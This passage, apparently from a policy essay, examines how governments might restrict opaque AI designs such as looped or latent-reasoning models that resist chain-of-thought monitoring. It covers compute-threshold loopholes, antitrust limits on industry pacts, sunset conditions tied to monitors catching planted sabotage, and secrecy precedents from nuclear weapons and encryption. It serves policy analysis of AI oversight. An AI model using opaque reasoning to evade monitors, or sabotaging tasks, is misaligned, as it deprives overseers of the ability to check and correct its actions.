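Open-weight models are the easiest to inspect, because their architecture is public and anyone can calculate their depth. They are also the hardest to control, because anyone can download them and no authority can recall the copies. Users can also change them, for example by adding loops and training the model a little further. Nanbeige's developers and ByteDance, both Chinese, have already released open-weight looped models. The EU code lists withholding a model's parameters at first as a possible precaution, which would give officials time to object before copies spread.

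A large market can influence foreign developers. The EU's AI Act, for example, applies to any company that offers a covered model in the EU, wherever it is based. A developer that needs European customers might prefer a single design that it can sell everywhere, but one that serves mainly its own country or its own researchers would have little reason to comply. A restriction would also affect customers. According to Froman's account of the Fable 5 ban, businesses outside the United States had to choose between American models that they could lose at any time and alternatives, many of them open Chinese models, that were a step behind. If one country restricted opaque designs and these turned out to be much cheaper, customers of its developers would face a similar choice.

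A rule could also miss small or efficient models. Suppose an ordinary model needs 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations to train, and looping saves 18%, the top of the range in the study Raschka cites. The looped version needs just under 10²⁵, so it falls outside the law's presumption of systemic risk, although it performs equally well and is harder to monitor. The Commission can still classify such a model as risky, but somebody has to notice it first. Raising the threshold would make this gap easier to exploit. The code's drafters expected the rules to apply to only 5 to 15 companies, and cited estimates that hundreds of models would pass 10²⁵ within a few years.

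### When rivals agree not to use a design

Without a law, companies that agreed among themselves to avoid opaque designs would risk violating competition law, which generally forbids rivals to agree to limit what they offer customers. Carmakers have twice faced legal action over agreements about technology. In 1969 the US Justice Department accused the largest American manufacturers of conspiring to delay pollution controls, and they settled. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to clean diesel exhaust better than the law required. Daimler escaped a fine because it had revealed the agreement.

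Those companies agreed to hold back something that protected the public, whereas AI companies would be holding back something that might endanger it. But good intentions may not make such an agreement legal. An American engineers' society once forbade its members to compete on price, arguing that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court rejected this defence in 1978, holding that the law doesn't allow rivals to decide that competition itself is harmful. A pact against looping would look similar, since it would also stop companies from competing to make AI cheaper.

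The antitrust risk depends largely on what the companies agree to do. They take little legal risk if they use the same monitorability test and publish their results, but each decides alone how to respond. Agreeing not to use any model that fails the test is riskier, and agreeing to avoid looping regardless of the results is probably the hardest to defend. The Justice Department can tell companies in advance whether it intends to challenge a plan, but customers could still sue. European law exempts some agreements that promote technical progress and benefit consumers, if the companies can prove that theirs does both.

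Officials can also take part in the companies' discussions. The European Commission already has a taskforce of companies that signed the code, chaired by the AI Office, to help them apply it consistently. Congress could go further and exempt safety agreements from competition law. It could instead require every company to follow the same rule, since companies that obey a statute aren't conspiring with each other.

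### When a rule should end

A ban on opaque reasoning could stop being useful if people found a reliable way to read models' internal states, or if ordinary transformers learned to do nearly all their reasoning without text.

The experts who led the drafting of the EU code recommended updating it regularly, for example every two years, with emergency changes in very rare cases. Two years is a long time in this field. The position paper of July 2025 treated latent reasoning mainly as a future threat, and Astra was released less than 14 months later. A shorter interval for technical figures, such as a maximum depth, would let regulators adjust them without reopening the whole law.

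Tying the start or end of a law to a condition can be more useful than setting a date. The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI, 2026) has drafted an example for a hypothetical export law that would take effect only when AI had made compliance cheap. The Secretary of Commerce would first have to determine that an automated system could identify the models the law covered, with at most 1% false positives and 1% false negatives, for no more than $10,000 per model. A condition could also end a law. For example, a ban on latent reasoning could lapse once independent testers found that a monitor without access to any chain of thought caught planted sabotage as often as today's monitors do with access to one.

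The acceptable error rate would depend on the number of checks. A 1% false-alarm rate is tolerable when officials check a few dozen models. At that rate, a monitor that reviewed a million actions a day would raise 10,000 false alarms, and staff would soon stop reading them.

LawAI concedes that nothing in its sample wording forces the Secretary to decide, so a government that opposed the law could delay it indefinitely. If a ban were written to end when a condition was met, the same inaction would keep it in force. Lawmakers could make the ban expire after, say, three years unless they renewed it. This would protect developers from an obsolete rule, but a company may keep working on opaque designs so as to have one ready when the ban expires.

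### Keeping algorithms secret

A government could also try to stop people from publishing opaque designs, which would restrict knowledge as well as products. MIRI's draft would apply this to research into better ways of training general AI. The United States has tried similar restrictions on publishing about nuclear weapons and encryption.

Under a 1946 U.S. law, information about the design of nuclear weapons is secret from the moment anyone produces it, even a private citizen who has never seen a classified document. The Soviet Union, with help from spies, still tested a bomb in 1949, four years after the first American test. In the 1960s an American weapons laboratory asked three young physicists with no access to secret information to design a bomb, and they had a workable design in about three years. In 1979 the government persuaded a court to block a magazine article on the hydrogen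 bomb, but gave up after a newspaper printed similar information.

Nuclear weapons have spread slowly, partly because of secrecy but largely because plutonium and enriched uranium are hard to make and governments control them. The obvious counterpart in AI is advanced chips. If governments don't control the chips, there is much less to stop someone who independently discovers a secret design from using it.

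Secrecy can also reveal what it is meant to hide. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that Western scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, concluded that they were working on a bomb, and wrote to Stalin. If American laboratories suddenly stopped publishing on latent reasoning, Chinese researchers might draw a similar conclusion.

Encryption is a closer match because it is software. Until the late 1990s the United States treated strong encryption as a weapon and generally let companies export only products with short keys, often of 40 bits. Such a key has about a trillion possible values, and in 1995 a French researcher broke one in eight days by trying values on ordinary workstations. Despite the controls, Phil Zimmermann's strong encryption program PGP spread abroad after its release in 1991. The government investigated Zimmermann for three years without bringing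 charges. Supporters also printed the program's code as a book, since the export rules didn't cover books. Federal judges ruled that such code was protected speech, and the government relaxed the controls in 2000, before the courts had settled the question.

The controls left many users with weak encryption for years, because software companies found it awkward to maintain two versions of a product. Some of the damage lasted much longer than the policy. In 2015, researchers found that many websites' software still supported the old export-strength keys, and that attackers could make the sites fall back on them.

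Secrecy can no longer protect the basic ideas behind looping and latent reasoning. Researchers described a looped transformer in 2018, and Coconut's central step can be explained in one sentence. Companies can still keep secret how to make such a design work in a very large model, which takes expensive experiments to learn. They already have commercial reasons to guard that knowledge, and a legal duty to do so might slow its spread by a few months or years.

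Secrecy would also make a rule about design harder to enforce, because outside researchers couldn't warn regulators about an architecture that nobody may describe, or build tools to interpret it. Plan A calls for openness partly for this reason. A government that chose secrecy would need inspectors with full access to the companies' research, and would have to rely on them to notice such architectures without outside help.
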